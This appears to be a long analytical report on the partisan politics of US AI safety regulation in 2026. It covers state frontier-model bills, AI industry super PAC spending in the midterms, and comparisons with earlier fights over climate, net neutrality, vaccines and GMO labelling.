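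In the Illinois audit, the auditor checks only whether a company is following its own safety plan, so a company could follow a poor plan perfectly and still release a dangerous model. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, made this point and wants outside experts to judge the models' risks next. TechNet, a trade group, had the opposite worry, that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without a national standard.

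Illinois Republicans mostly supported the bill anyway. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), it passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, and Dougherty reports that all five opponents were Republicans. Democrats hold 40 seats in the Senate and 78 in the House, so at least 12 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives must have voted yes. The Republican leaders of both chambers co-sponsored the bill. Six other Republican senators added their names after the unanimous House vote, which suggests they expected being associated with the bill to help them more than hurt them.

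Illinois passed a stronger law than California did, and with more obvious Republican support. One reason may be that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the bill. An OpenAI representative told legislators that the company would prefer federal rules but could accept matching state rules. The timing probably helped too, since the legislature voted in May 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model had already alarmed Republicans in Washington. Republicans also gave up fairly little by voting for the bill, since they didn't have enough votes to stop it.

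The sponsor, Democrat Mary Edly-Allen, also gave up provisions she had proposed in February. Her bill *SB3261* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) would also have covered large chatbots and required companies to publish child protection plans. SB 315 leaves both out. It also gives individuals no right to sue and stops Illinois cities from writing their own rules.

### California tries outside checks again

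In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, a bill by the Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney. It sets rules for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors. This restores part of what Wiener had removed from SB 53, but regulating assessors differs from requiring every large developer to undergo an assessment each year, as Illinois does.

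McNerney's bill also lost a proposed state commission on AI standards and safety before it became law. The January version would have created the commission, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026). Five Democrats on the Senate's appropriations committee voted for that version and two Republicans voted against it, and the full Senate passed it 31 to 7. The commission was still in the bill's title when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) considered it in July, but it is not in the title of the final law.

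The Assembly passed the final version by 67 to 6. The Senate then approved it with no votes against, although LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) gives the total as 39 in one place and 37 in another. Even a total of 37 must include at least seven Republicans. Removing the commission from the bill probably won some of them over, given the party gap that Jacobson and colleagues found on expanding government's capacity. The summer's hacking incidents, which came between the two Senate votes, may also have changed some minds.

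### The White House memo to Utah

Republicans control Utah's whole state government. In early 2026, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work for Google, proposed HB 286, a bill much like SB 53. It would have made frontier developers publish plans for safety and child protection, assess risks and report certain incidents. It would also have protected whistleblowers. A House committee approved it unanimously, according to PYMNTS.

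On 12 February, the White House sent Utah's Republican Senate leader a memo opposing HB 286 (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, 2026), calls it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gives no further reason. The bill's Republican sponsor in the state Senate said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he didn't explain them when KUER (2026) asked what they were.

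The House's Republican majority leader then set the bill aside, and it never got a final vote, as Utah Public Radio (2026) reported. In NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), Fiefia blames the White House. The memo is the most likely cause, because nobody on the committee had opposed the bill and it stalled soon after the president's staff condemned it. However, Fiefia has an interest in that explanation, and the majority leader may have had reasons of his own.

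The bill failed despite its appeal to child protection. During the floor debate, Fiefia described a teenager whose death he blamed on a chatbot that its developer had rushed out, and Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had exempted child safety. Other Utah bills on chatbots and deepfakes kept advancing, according to News From The States' *White House blocks Utah AI bill*, so the White House apparently objected to the duties on frontier developers rather than to every state AI rule.

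Some conservatives thought the White House's intervention was a mistake. A 2026 *Washington Examiner* opinion piece, "Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation," defended the bill on conservative grounds, pointing out that it created no new agency and gave trial lawyers no new basis for lawsuits.

### Texas and Florida

Texas passed a broad AI law, HB 149, in 2025, but it doesn't require testing or auditing of frontier models. It bans people from developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate illegally or produce child sexual abuse material. State agencies have to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and can't use AI to rate citizens on their behaviour ("social scoring"). Its Republican sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, had started with a much broader bill that placed duties on companies whose AI helps make important decisions about people.

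The December order left the Texas law in place but may have discouraged new ones. David Dunmoyer of the conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation told Roll Call that there was "a lot of disappointment" in Texas and that lawmakers wanted to "pause and wait". The order put states' federal broadband money at risk, of which Texas was due to receive $1.27 billion. The pause had little practical effect, because the Texas legislature doesn't meet in 2026.

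Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* also quotes Kevin Welch of the digital rights group EFF-Austin, who expected the administration to threaten Democratic states and settle disagreements with Republican ones through dialogue. The administration's dialogue with Utah consisted of one sentence. The administration can sue a Democratic state, but a Republican legislature may give way without a lawsuit because its leaders need the president's goodwill.

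Florida's leaders were less deferential. When Trump signed the order, Governor Ron DeSantis replied that it "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action". Florida already required disclaimers on political advertisements that use AI and had created penalties for AI-generated child pornography. Dana Trabulsy, a Republican state representative, told NOTUS that "doing nothing shouldn't be an option". But DeSantis's proposed AI "bill of rights" dealt mainly with protections for residents and with data centres, so Florida is a better example of Republicans defending states' power to regulate AI than of Republicans regulating frontier developers.

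### Why Trump singled out Colorado

Colorado's SB 205 is the only state law that Trump's December order names. Democrats passed it in 2024. It required companies to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination when AI helped make important decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to. It didn't require anyone to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

In the order, Trump objected to how Colorado's law defined discrimination. If a bank's software turns down more Black applicants than white ones because it gives weight to postcodes, that result could count as discrimination under the law even if nobody intended it. Lawyers call this disparate impact. In Texas, disparate impact isn't enough to prove a violation without evidence that the bank or the developer meant to discriminate. Trump says a law like Colorado's forces companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, which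 connects his objection to his earlier campaign against "woke AI".

A leaked draft of the order had also attacked California's SB 53, calling the idea of catastrophic risk "purely speculative", according to MultiState. The final version didn't mention the law. The White House hasn't explained why, but SB 53 was a less convenient target because major developers had accepted it and it had nothing to do with race.

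Colorado's Democrats had doubts about their own law as well. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, and the working group that was revising it before Trump's order included business representatives. MultiState thinks Colorado's difficulties are one reason no other state passed a similar law in 2025. Trump could claim a victory when the state replaced the law with a weaker one in May 2026, but Democrats were already retreating from it.

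### Votes on state AI bills before ChatGPT

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) examined how party relates to AI laws across all 50 states. The researchers found 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which only 27 became law, and collected over 1,700 individual votes from 32 roll calls. Two coders sorted the bills by whether they protected consumers, for instance from discrimination or misuse of AI. Most of the others promoted economic development.

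On consumer protection bills, the researchers estimated that a Democrat had a 99.8% chance of voting yes and a Republican 84%, after accounting for ideology and conditions in the state. In both parties, more conservative legislators were less likely to vote yes. On the other bills, neither party nor ideology made a consistent difference. This fits what Jacobson and colleagues saw in Idaho and Colorado, where a bill's subject and the policy tools it used affected how much the parties divided over it.

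The 84% figure also means that most Republicans voted for consumer protection. But the bills Republicans disliked most may never have reached the sample, as with the enacted laws that Jacobson and colleagues studied. Most Republican legislators in Illinois also voted for SB 315 (at least 44 of 59, or 75%).

Parinandi and colleagues also studied which states adopt AI laws. They found weak evidence that states under full Democratic control were more likely to do so, and Democratic control made no clear difference to whether legislators introduced AI bills. The link with economic conditions was more consistent, with states less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. The researchers suspect that legislators didn't want to look preoccupied with AI while voters worried about their jobs.

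They also report that AI votes became more partisan over the four years and ended up more partisan than the average vote. I am wary of this result.

The formula printed in the paper would give a perfect party-line vote the same score, zero, as a unanimous one. This may be a misprint, but the estimates for individual legislators are safer to rely on. None of the bills in the study regulated frontier developers. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* examines bills from 43 states in 2023 and 2024 and describes a similar contrast, with Republicans emphasising economic growth and Democrats emphasising safeguards.

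### How much does party control predict?

Party control predicts fairly well which states have passed frontier safety laws. All three that have, California, New York and Illinois, were among the roughly 16 states Democrats fully controlled in 2026. Three states picked at random from the 50 would all be in that group about 3% of the time. But New York and Illinois copied California, so the three decisions were hardly independent, and about 13 other states under full Democratic control had not passed such a law. Utah's committee vote also suggests that a Republican state might have passed one if the White House had not intervened.

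Party control explains much less about how strong a safety law is than about whether a state passes one. California's Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 and New York's weakened the RAISE Act, while Illinois added annual audits with Republican votes. The largest developers' positions on the bills fit these outcomes better, though companies may just support bills that require little of them.

How much party affects a bill's content depends on the subject. Colorado and Texas wrote very different rules on discrimination, broadly in line with their governing parties' positions on civil rights. But a Utah Republican and a California Democrat proposed nearly the same duties in their bills on frontier models.

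The small number of states may also matter less than it seems. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, and a safety plan published to comply with California's law can be read by anyone. Republican legislators who take up a bill like Fiefia's in 2027 will be able to point out that Trump has since signed an accord endorsing outside auditors, though the White House could still object to a state requiring them.

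## Did AI money and AI anger change the 2026 elections?

AI executives and investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Their money may have changed the results of a few primaries, but there is little sign that it decided any race in November. Anger about AI and data centres probably helped some Democrats, but most of them would likely have won anyway, because voters had turned against Donald Trump over prices, tariffs and military action against Iran.

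### The two funding networks

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs that supports replacing state AI laws with light national rules. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. The network raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

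Public First wants stricter AI rules. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who also speaks for Americans for Responsible Innovation, leads it with Chris Stewart, a Republican. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that its non-profit, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic told the non-profit not to spend its money on elections. A restricted gift can still help campaigns, though, by paying for other work and freeing up other donations.

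The networks' policies are closer than their rivalry suggests. A CNBC article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu reports that both support some guardrails, including protections for children online, and that they differ most over preemption. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reports that Leading the Future even supported Jay Obernolte in his June primary. Shortly afterward, he released a draft bill that combined preemption with mandatory audits.

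Each network has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future's are called Think Big and American Mission. Separate names help because a Republican primary voter might distrust a group that also elects Democrats, and because they let a network advertise in each party's language. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes a $372,000 American Mission campaign that promoted Chris Gober, a Texas candidate, as a "MAGA warrior". The ad mentioned investment in technology to "defeat China" but never explicitly mentioned AI.

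Leading the Future's larger aim, copied from the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, is to have allies in both parties whoever wins. Party leaders can't easily commit their party to opposing an industry when many of their own members are allied with it. Public First courts both parties because a safety law will need votes from each.

Democrats who know about the donors' other gifts have little reason to think of the Leading the Future network as neutral between the parties. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and that the Brockmans gave $50 million, primarily to Republican campaigns. The network's only named Democratic funder, the investor Ron Conway, said in October that he wouldn't donate again.

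### What the money bought

NDTV Profit published a syndicated count of the results two days after the election, when two races involving Leading the Future's candidates were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit | More than $63 million, according to Public First |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
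| Share elected | 85% | 59% |

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a lower total of $79 million for all AI super PACs, taken from writer Molly White's tracker. That total covers only House and Senate races, so it leaves out the over $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Florida's election for governor. The networks' own totals may also include other costs.

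Leading the Future's 85% win rate is high mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats, which the same party wins almost regardless of whom it nominates. A donor who supports 40 nominees in such seats can expect about 40 victories without changing any result. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. They included Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, who each received more than $500,000 in support from American Mission. Fox News had called Flint's district "reliably Republican" during the primaries, so even backing candidates in seemingly safe seats did not always work. One exception was Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat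 who held a competitive seat.

Public First did badly with Republicans too. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans supported by either network lost. Party therefore seems to predict the result better than a candidate's position on AI does, and a group that chose Democrats at random would also have done well.

Money is more likely to matter in a primary, where the candidates share a party label and voters may know little about them. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. The results there were also mixed. The group helped Melissa Bean win a House nomination in Illinois, but Fortune (2026) reported that AI and cryptocurrency money "lost often" in that state's Democratic primaries.

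Public First's best claim to have changed a result is in North Carolina, where it spent $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, one of the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission. She led by just over 1,000 votes when Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) was published. Many things could account for a margin that small, and Public First's spending is plausibly one of them.

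Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee their support on AI policy. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported for governor of Florida, later backed state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails.

### The Bores primary

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. In the June Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, but he lost to Micah Lasher.

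Published spending totals for the race range from $21.3 million to $27 million. Sledge's total of $21.3 million comes from federal filings and covers the two networks. The separate figures for each network add up to about $23 million, perhaps because they include spending outside those filings. Fortune (2026) gives $27 million and refers to several pro-safety super PACs, so its total probably includes other groups.

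By any of these counts, more AI money was spent for Bores than against him, so his loss is weak evidence that industry money can defeat a supporter of AI regulation. The attacks may still have hurt him. But Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, and in his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

The race had a clearer effect on the donors. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift after OpenAI employees objected, and in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The network had wanted to frighten legislators away from AI, but it made one of them, Bores, famous for the issue. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes him saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

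### The Graham race

In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future supported Republican senator Darline Graham in the final weeks. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" in ads that accused her of caring more about a data centre than about the cost of living. Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

The reported sums differ here too. UA.News, summarising TechCrunch, gives a combined $4.8 million for American Mission and a newer group, Building the Future. The Daily Caller News Foundation's figure of over $2 million covers American Mission alone. NDTV Profit's $4.1 million and the $4.5 million in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) may come from earlier filings. Super PACs can't give money to candidates, so the groups must have spent it on Graham's behalf, although Newsweek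 describes her as "taking in" the money.

Graham's defeat doesn't show that AI money harmed her, because Building the Future stepped in as her seat looked increasingly vulnerable, and she might have lost by more without it. It also doesn't show that data centres were the reason she lost, since Andrews also ran on children's online safety and phone-free schools, and Democrats gained Senate seats in Texas, Kansas, Iowa, Ohio and North Carolina in the same election.

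### What voters said in the exit polls

The most-quoted evidence that AI influenced votes comes from the NBC exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres either "crucial" (23%) or "a major factor" (33%) in their choice for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report the same two shares but say the question was about data centres alone. According to MeriTalk, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans gave one of the two answers.

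Voters could call any number of issues a major factor, so the 56% may include people whose votes data centres would never have changed. AI ranks much lower when voters compare issues. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked highest. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all* (Knox, 2026) also reports that the voters NBC polled were most concerned about the economy.

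Ranking questions may understate how much AI matters to voters, though, because a voter who angrily blames a data centre for her electricity bill could still choose the cost of living as her top issue. Several Democrats campaigned on the link between data centres and electricity bills.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, but most of those who did still voted Republican. This is a reason to be cautious about attributing election results to anger over data centres.

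### Did the anger win seats?

Newsweek rated members of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election were boosters. But most House Republicans may be boosters, since NOTUS had classified nearly 70% of the Republicans it studied as positive about AI. If the same share of House Republicans were boosters, a random group of 15 would include 13 or more about one time in eight. Newsweek also says that 60% of the defeated Republican senators had booster scores, but its own count is two out of five, or 40%.

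Slade, Stockton and colleagues count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who supported a federal data-centre moratorium, 17 of whom took a seat from Republicans (*The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*). The count can't show whether supporting a moratorium helped, because it omits supporters who lost and Democrats who won without mentioning one.

The strongest evidence comes from an August survey of 1,000 adults, which the researchers who ran it described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Among people who opposed local data centres, 48% planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. The link between opposing data centres and planning to vote Democratic remained when the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic traits.

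Even so, the survey can't show whether people opposed data centres or supported the Democrat first. Some may have turned against data centres because the Democrat they already liked was campaigning against them, a pattern like the one Gabriel Lenz found in his study of the 2000 campaign. Interviewing the same people before and after the campaign would help to show which came first.

The national swing is a simpler explanation for most of the results. CBS News (2026) calls the election a referendum on Trump and reports that most voters thought his tariffs had hurt the economy, his immigration efforts had gone too far and military action against Iran was wrong. The AP Voter Poll of more than 100,000 people found Democrats gaining among young, Hispanic, Black and lower-income voters (WHYY, *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump*, 2026). An issue that mattered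 mainly near data centres wouldn't produce such a broad shift.

It could still have tipped some close races. If data centres moved one voter in 100 from the Republican to the Democrat, the margin would change by two points. That would decide a race that ended 50.5% to 49.5%, but not most of the seats Democrats gained.

### What each party may conclude

Politicians will act on what they believe happened, and many Democrats believe that attacking the AI industry works. According to Newsweek, their campaigns and allied groups spent $140 million on ads against data centres, more than the two AI networks' reported spending combined. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, predicted in the syndicated article carried by NDTV Profit that members of Congress will fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's money. Democrats therefore have a good reason to seek issue ownership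 of AI, which neither party had before the election.

Newsweek's ratings put the parties' average positions close together on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. The parties clearly divided only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. If Democrats present model testing as part of the same campaign against "AI billionaires", Republicans may start to treat it as a Democratic cause too, and Democrats could lose Republican votes on safety.

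Republicans have reasons both to shift their position on AI and to keep it. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that "beat China" had failed to resonate where the party needed it. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, whose Utah safety bill the White House had opposed, criticised AI super PACs during his state Senate race and won in June. But Texas governor Greg Abbott stopped new data-centre permits and still lost. Republicans could conclude from Abbott's defeat that he shifted too late, or that shifting doesn't help.

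The remaining Republicans in Congress may also have less reason to worry about the voters who turned on their colleagues. Many of the defeated members, such as Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, held competitive seats. The survivors tend to represent safer seats, where a primary challenger backed by Trump is often more dangerous than a Democrat. Trump has kept praising data centres since the election.

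Public First helped elect Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, two Democrats who wrote state AI laws, and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. But several other Republicans it backed lost, so it has fewer allies in the party whose votes a safety bill needs. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". That threshold is less of a problem for his network, because 41 senators can block a bill.

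## What do earlier technology policy fights show?

Six earlier American disputes over new technologies and scientific risks offer useful comparisons with AI: climate change, net neutrality, vaccines, genetically modified food, online platforms' liability and cryptocurrency. Only the disputes over genetically modified food and cryptocurrency led to broad federal laws that many members of both parties voted for. In both cases, most of the industry wanted the law.

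### Climate change

George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised to fight the greenhouse effect when he ran for president in 1988. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that bound the United States but not developing countries such as China, so the parties still agreed on at least that point. In 2009 only eight House Republicans voted for a bill to cap emissions, which passed the House 219 to 212 but never received a Senate vote.

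*The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) uses ten Gallup polls to track how voters divided over global warming. In 2001, 60% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans said its effects had already begun. By 2010, 70% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans said so, and the gap had grown from 11 points to 41. About two-thirds of that growth came from the drop among Republicans, which mostly happened after 2007. The recession may have contributed to the drop, but Democrats gave almost the same answers in 2010 as in 2007.

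Democrats and Republicans who thought they knew more about global warming were further apart on whether it had begun. Among Democrats, 79% of those who said they understood global warming very well believed it had begun, compared with 62% of other Democrats. Among Republicans, the figures were 37% and 44%. Zaller's theory of party cues predicts this kind of split among attentive voters. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found similar patterns for other environmental problems, so the split over global warming may be part of a wider division.

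Researchers disagree about who started the partisan divide over climate change. McCright and Dunlap emphasise the conservative think tanks and fossil-fuel companies that disputed the science in the 1990s, and the Republican leaders who took up their arguments after winning Congress in 1994. They also blame journalists for quoting "both sides" of a question on which most scientists agreed.

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, put more weight on the Democrats' role. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of news coverage, and found that changes in climate scepticism were associated with messages from party leaders, especially Democratic ones. They also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans, and conclude that Republicans reacted against a cause they had come to associate with Democrats.

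These explanations are compatible. Think tanks could supply arguments against climate science, and Democrats such as Al Gore gave Republicans a reason to want those arguments by campaigning on climate change.

Politicians drive only some of the public's doubts about science. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that exposure to news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' scepticism about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution, which presumably owe more to religion. Few Americans have religious views about frontier AI audits, so political leaders can probably influence opinion on AI safety, as they can on climate change.

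Democratic leaders will have many more chances to talk about AI safety from January. If Merkley and Stecula are right, these leaders could make Republican voters more hostile to audits just by campaigning loudly for them. A Republican who is willing to speak first in favor of a bill may help it more than several prominent Democrats would.

### Net neutrality and broadband privacy

Net neutrality is the principle that companies selling internet access should treat all lawful traffic alike, without blocking or slowing some websites or charging others for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has five members, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The FCC adopted strong net neutrality rules in February 2015, repealed them in December 2017 and restored them in April 2024. Each vote was 3 to 2, with the president's party in the majority. In January 2025 a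 federal appeals court ended these reversals by ruling that the FCC had no power to impose such rules.

Voters were much less divided. Shortly before the 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules, the University of Maryland programme that later asked about AI testing briefed people on the arguments and found that 83% opposed repeal, including 75% of Republicans. In May 2018 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to undo the repeal, but only three Republicans voted yes, including John Kennedy, who now wants kill switches in AI models. The House never voted on the measure.

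The net neutrality fight is a discouraging precedent for anyone who expects popular support to carry an AI safety bill. Republican senators could go against most of their own voters because few people choose a senator based on the rules for internet traffic. The party's leaders had also taken a position. When Barack Obama called for strong rules in November 2014, Ted Cruz described net neutrality as "Obamacare for the Internet". But the split predated Obama's statement, since the FCC had already divided 3 to 2 along party lines over weaker rules in 2010.

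The FCC's privacy rules for broadband companies didn't last even that long. In October 2016 the commission voted 3 to 2 to make the companies get customers' permission before using or sharing their browsing history. Congress cancelled the rules the following March under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority overturn a recent regulation and stops the agency from issuing a similar one. The Senate voted 50 to 48 for repeal, entirely along party lines. The House voted 215 to 205, with 15 Republicans joining the Democrats against it. Trump signed the repeal in April 2017.

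An AI safety law would be similarly fragile if it let a regulator decide developers' important duties. If Congress let the commerce secretary decide whether developers need an outside audit, a new administration could drop the requirement without asking Congress. Repealing an audit requirement written into the law itself would normally take 60 votes in the Senate, although an administration could still decline to enforce it.

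The FCC also tried to stop states from adopting their own net neutrality rules. In 2019 a court rejected its blanket ban, reasoning that the FCC couldn't forbid states to regulate broadband this way after saying it lacked the authority to do so itself. California's law, written by Scott Wiener, survived an industry challenge in 2022, so broadband companies still had to follow net neutrality rules in the most populous state despite having won in Washington.

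### The vaccines for HPV and hepatitis B

HPV is a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. In 2006 federal health officials recommended a new vaccine, Gardasil, for all girls aged 11 or 12, and state politicians soon fought over whether schools should require it. Hepatitis B can also spread through sex and cause cancer, but when officials recommended vaccinating all children against it in the 1990s, states added the vaccine to their school requirements with little argument.

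*A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (Kahan, 2013) reports that about 90% of children still got the hepatitis B vaccine while legislators were arguing about the HPV vaccine. By 2013, only 33% of adolescent girls had completed the HPV series.

Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, blame much of the difference on Merck, which made Gardasil. Merck sought fast-track approval, which at first limited the vaccine to girls because cervical cancer was the disease serious enough to qualify. It then funded lobbying of state legislatures by Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. Merck also agreed to make large campaign contributions to the Republican governor of Texas, Rick Perry, who ordered schools to require the vaccine. The state's Republican-controlled legislature overturned his order.

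The hepatitis B vaccine had become a school requirement with less publicity. Public health boards added it, usually without a vote in the legislature, and most parents could learn about it from their child's doctor. Kahan thinks the HPV vaccine could have been introduced the same way about three years later, but Merck wanted to establish Gardasil before a rival vaccine reached the market.

#### An experiment with invented experts

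*Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) tested part of this explanation on 1,538 Americans, using a questionnaire to measure their values. "Hierarchical individualists" favour traditional social roles and want people to look after themselves, while "egalitarian communitarians" favour equality and collective responsibility.

Some participants rated the vaccine's risks and benefits without reading any arguments. Others first read one argument for vaccinating all girls and one against. In one version, the arguments were attributed to invented professors whose photographs and book titles, such as *The War on American Manhood*, hinted at their values. The figures below are the researchers' estimates of perceived risk for typical members of the two groups, on a scale from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest).

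| What participants read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Both arguments, with no professor identified | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Both arguments, each from the professor people would expect | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Both arguments, with the professors swapped | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

The groups disagreed more when given balanced arguments, and seemed to disagree more still when each argument came from the kind of person they expected to make it. When a professor who seemed to hold conservative values defended the vaccine and one who seemed to hold egalitarian values attacked it, the difference between the groups nearly disappeared. For frontier audits, the equivalent might be a retired general arguing for them and a civil-liberties lawyer arguing against them.

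The experiment measured cultural values rather than party. Those values and the choice of professor together explained only about 7% of the variation in people's answers. The participants who saw the professors answered in August 2007, four months after the others, so some of the increase from 0.57 to 0.83 could reflect news during those months. The comparison between expected and swapped professors doesn't have that problem.

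Merck's role is harder to test. Doctors usually give the hepatitis B vaccine to babies, which makes it easier for parents to ignore the connection with sex, so the HPV vaccine might have caused some controversy even if Merck had waited.

#### Hepatitis B becomes controversial

The quiet route was less secure than it looked. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Trump's health secretary and a critic of vaccines, replaced the members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccination. CDC's *ACIP Recommends Individual-Based Decision-Making for Hepatitis B Vaccine for Infants* (2025) records that the new committee voted 8 to 3 on 5 December 2025 to let parents decide whether their baby gets the hepatitis B vaccine at birth when the mother tests negative for the virus. Scientific American's *CDC Formally Drops Guidance for Universal Hepatitis B Shots at Birth*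 reports that the agency followed the advice.

By then the parties' voters differed too. In a survey that ended four days before the committee's vote, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans said they would be likely to recommend the vaccine for a newborn in their household, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Although Public Overwhelmingly Supports Hepatitis B Vaccine for a Newborn, Partisan Differences* (2025). The survey can't show when that gap opened. The gap was wider on school requirements. In a September 2025 poll for Senate Republicans, reported by Axios, 50% of Republicans and 17% of Democrats at least somewhat supported Florida's plan to end its vaccine mandates.

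The health research organisation KFF found that just 9% of parents reported skipping or delaying the hepatitis B vaccine for their children (*Very Few Parents Report Skipping or Delaying the Hepatitis B Vaccine*, 2025). However, KFF (2026) found that the share of Democrats who trusted the CDC for reliable vaccine information had dropped nine points in recent months, to 55%. Among Republicans, the share was 43%.

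Some AI safety proposals also rely on technical experts inside government. Like the health boards, these experts could keep legislators from fighting over every detail by defining what counts as an adequate test. But a president who can replace the experts, or tell them what to conclude, can bring the party fight back. A bill could reduce this risk by giving the experts fixed terms and writing the basic testing duty into law.

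### Genetically modified food

Vermont's law, which took effect on 1 July 2016, was the first state law to require labels on genetically modified food regardless of whether other states did the same. Food companies disliked it because they would have to print special packaging for one small state or label their products everywhere. General Mills chose to label nationwide.

In July 2015 the House voted 275 to 150 to block state labelling laws and leave labels voluntary. A similar bill failed in the Senate in March 2016, when a motion to end debate got 48 votes, with 49 against. Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, then negotiated a compromise with Debbie Stabenow, a Michigan Democrat. It overrode Vermont's law but required companies across the country to disclose genetically modified ingredients. The Senate passed it 63 to 30 and the House 306 to 117, and Obama signed it four weeks after Vermont's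 law took effect.

The federal labelling requirement was weaker than Vermont's. Vermont's law required words on the package, while the federal law lets companies instead use a symbol or a digital code that shoppers have to scan. The federal law also gives the Agriculture Department no power to fine companies or recall unlabelled products. Bernie Sanders of Vermont opposed the bill, which overrode his state's law.

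Neither party had made genetically modified food a party issue. In a 2016 Pew survey, about four in ten people in each party thought it was worse for health than other food. Legislators of both parties from farming states had reasons to help farmers and food companies, much as some senators defend the music industry against AI.

The two Senate votes in 2016 resemble the choice over preemption of state AI laws. A plan to remove state rules without requiring anything in their place failed, while one that replaced them with a national disclosure requirement passed easily. Vermont's activists got disclosure in all 50 states but had to accept a standard they thought inadequate. Supporters of California's, New York's and Illinois's AI laws could face the same choice, but they would be in a stronger position than Vermont because developers can't easily abandon three such large markets.

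### Section 230 and online platforms

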